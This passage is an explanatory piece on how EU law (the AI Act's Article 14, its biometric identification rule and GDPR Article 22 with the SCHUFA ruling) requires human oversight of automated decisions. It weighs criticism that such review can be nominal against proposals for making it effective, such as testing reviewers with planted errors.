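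Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has a much clearer rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each check takes two minutes, confirming 1,000 matches a day takes about 67 hours of work, and cheaper inference doesn't change that. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

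In finance, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, creates a similar duty. It restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and many lawyers read it as requiring a person to take part in each decision it covers. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision. If a bank employee then signs a rejection based almost entirely on the score, that review may be too limited and come too late to satisfy Article 22.

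Critics object that such duties can produce review in name only. For example, a bank's records could show that a person approved every automated decision, even if one employee approved hundreds a day. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis that calls the overseer a potential "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. If blaming the overseer protects the firm, the firm has less reason to pay for better safeguards.

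Baum and Laux reply that, to satisfy the law, a person must be prepared and able to intervene effectively, as well as being in the right position. An employee who has ten seconds per decision wouldn't count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people can oversee agents by setting boundaries before the agents act, and argues that this is compatible with Article 14. For example, a bank might forbid its agent to reject any applicant whose income the agent couldn't verify. The paper leaves open who should be responsible for setting such boundaries.

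This answers the objection in principle, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But the article doesn't require firms to measure what share of errors their employees catch, and it sets no minimum. A bank whose employees overlook most errors could present the same training records, dashboards and stop buttons as a bank whose employees catch them. To tell the two apart, a regulator could ask each bank to insert known errors into the decisions its employees review and report how many they stopped.
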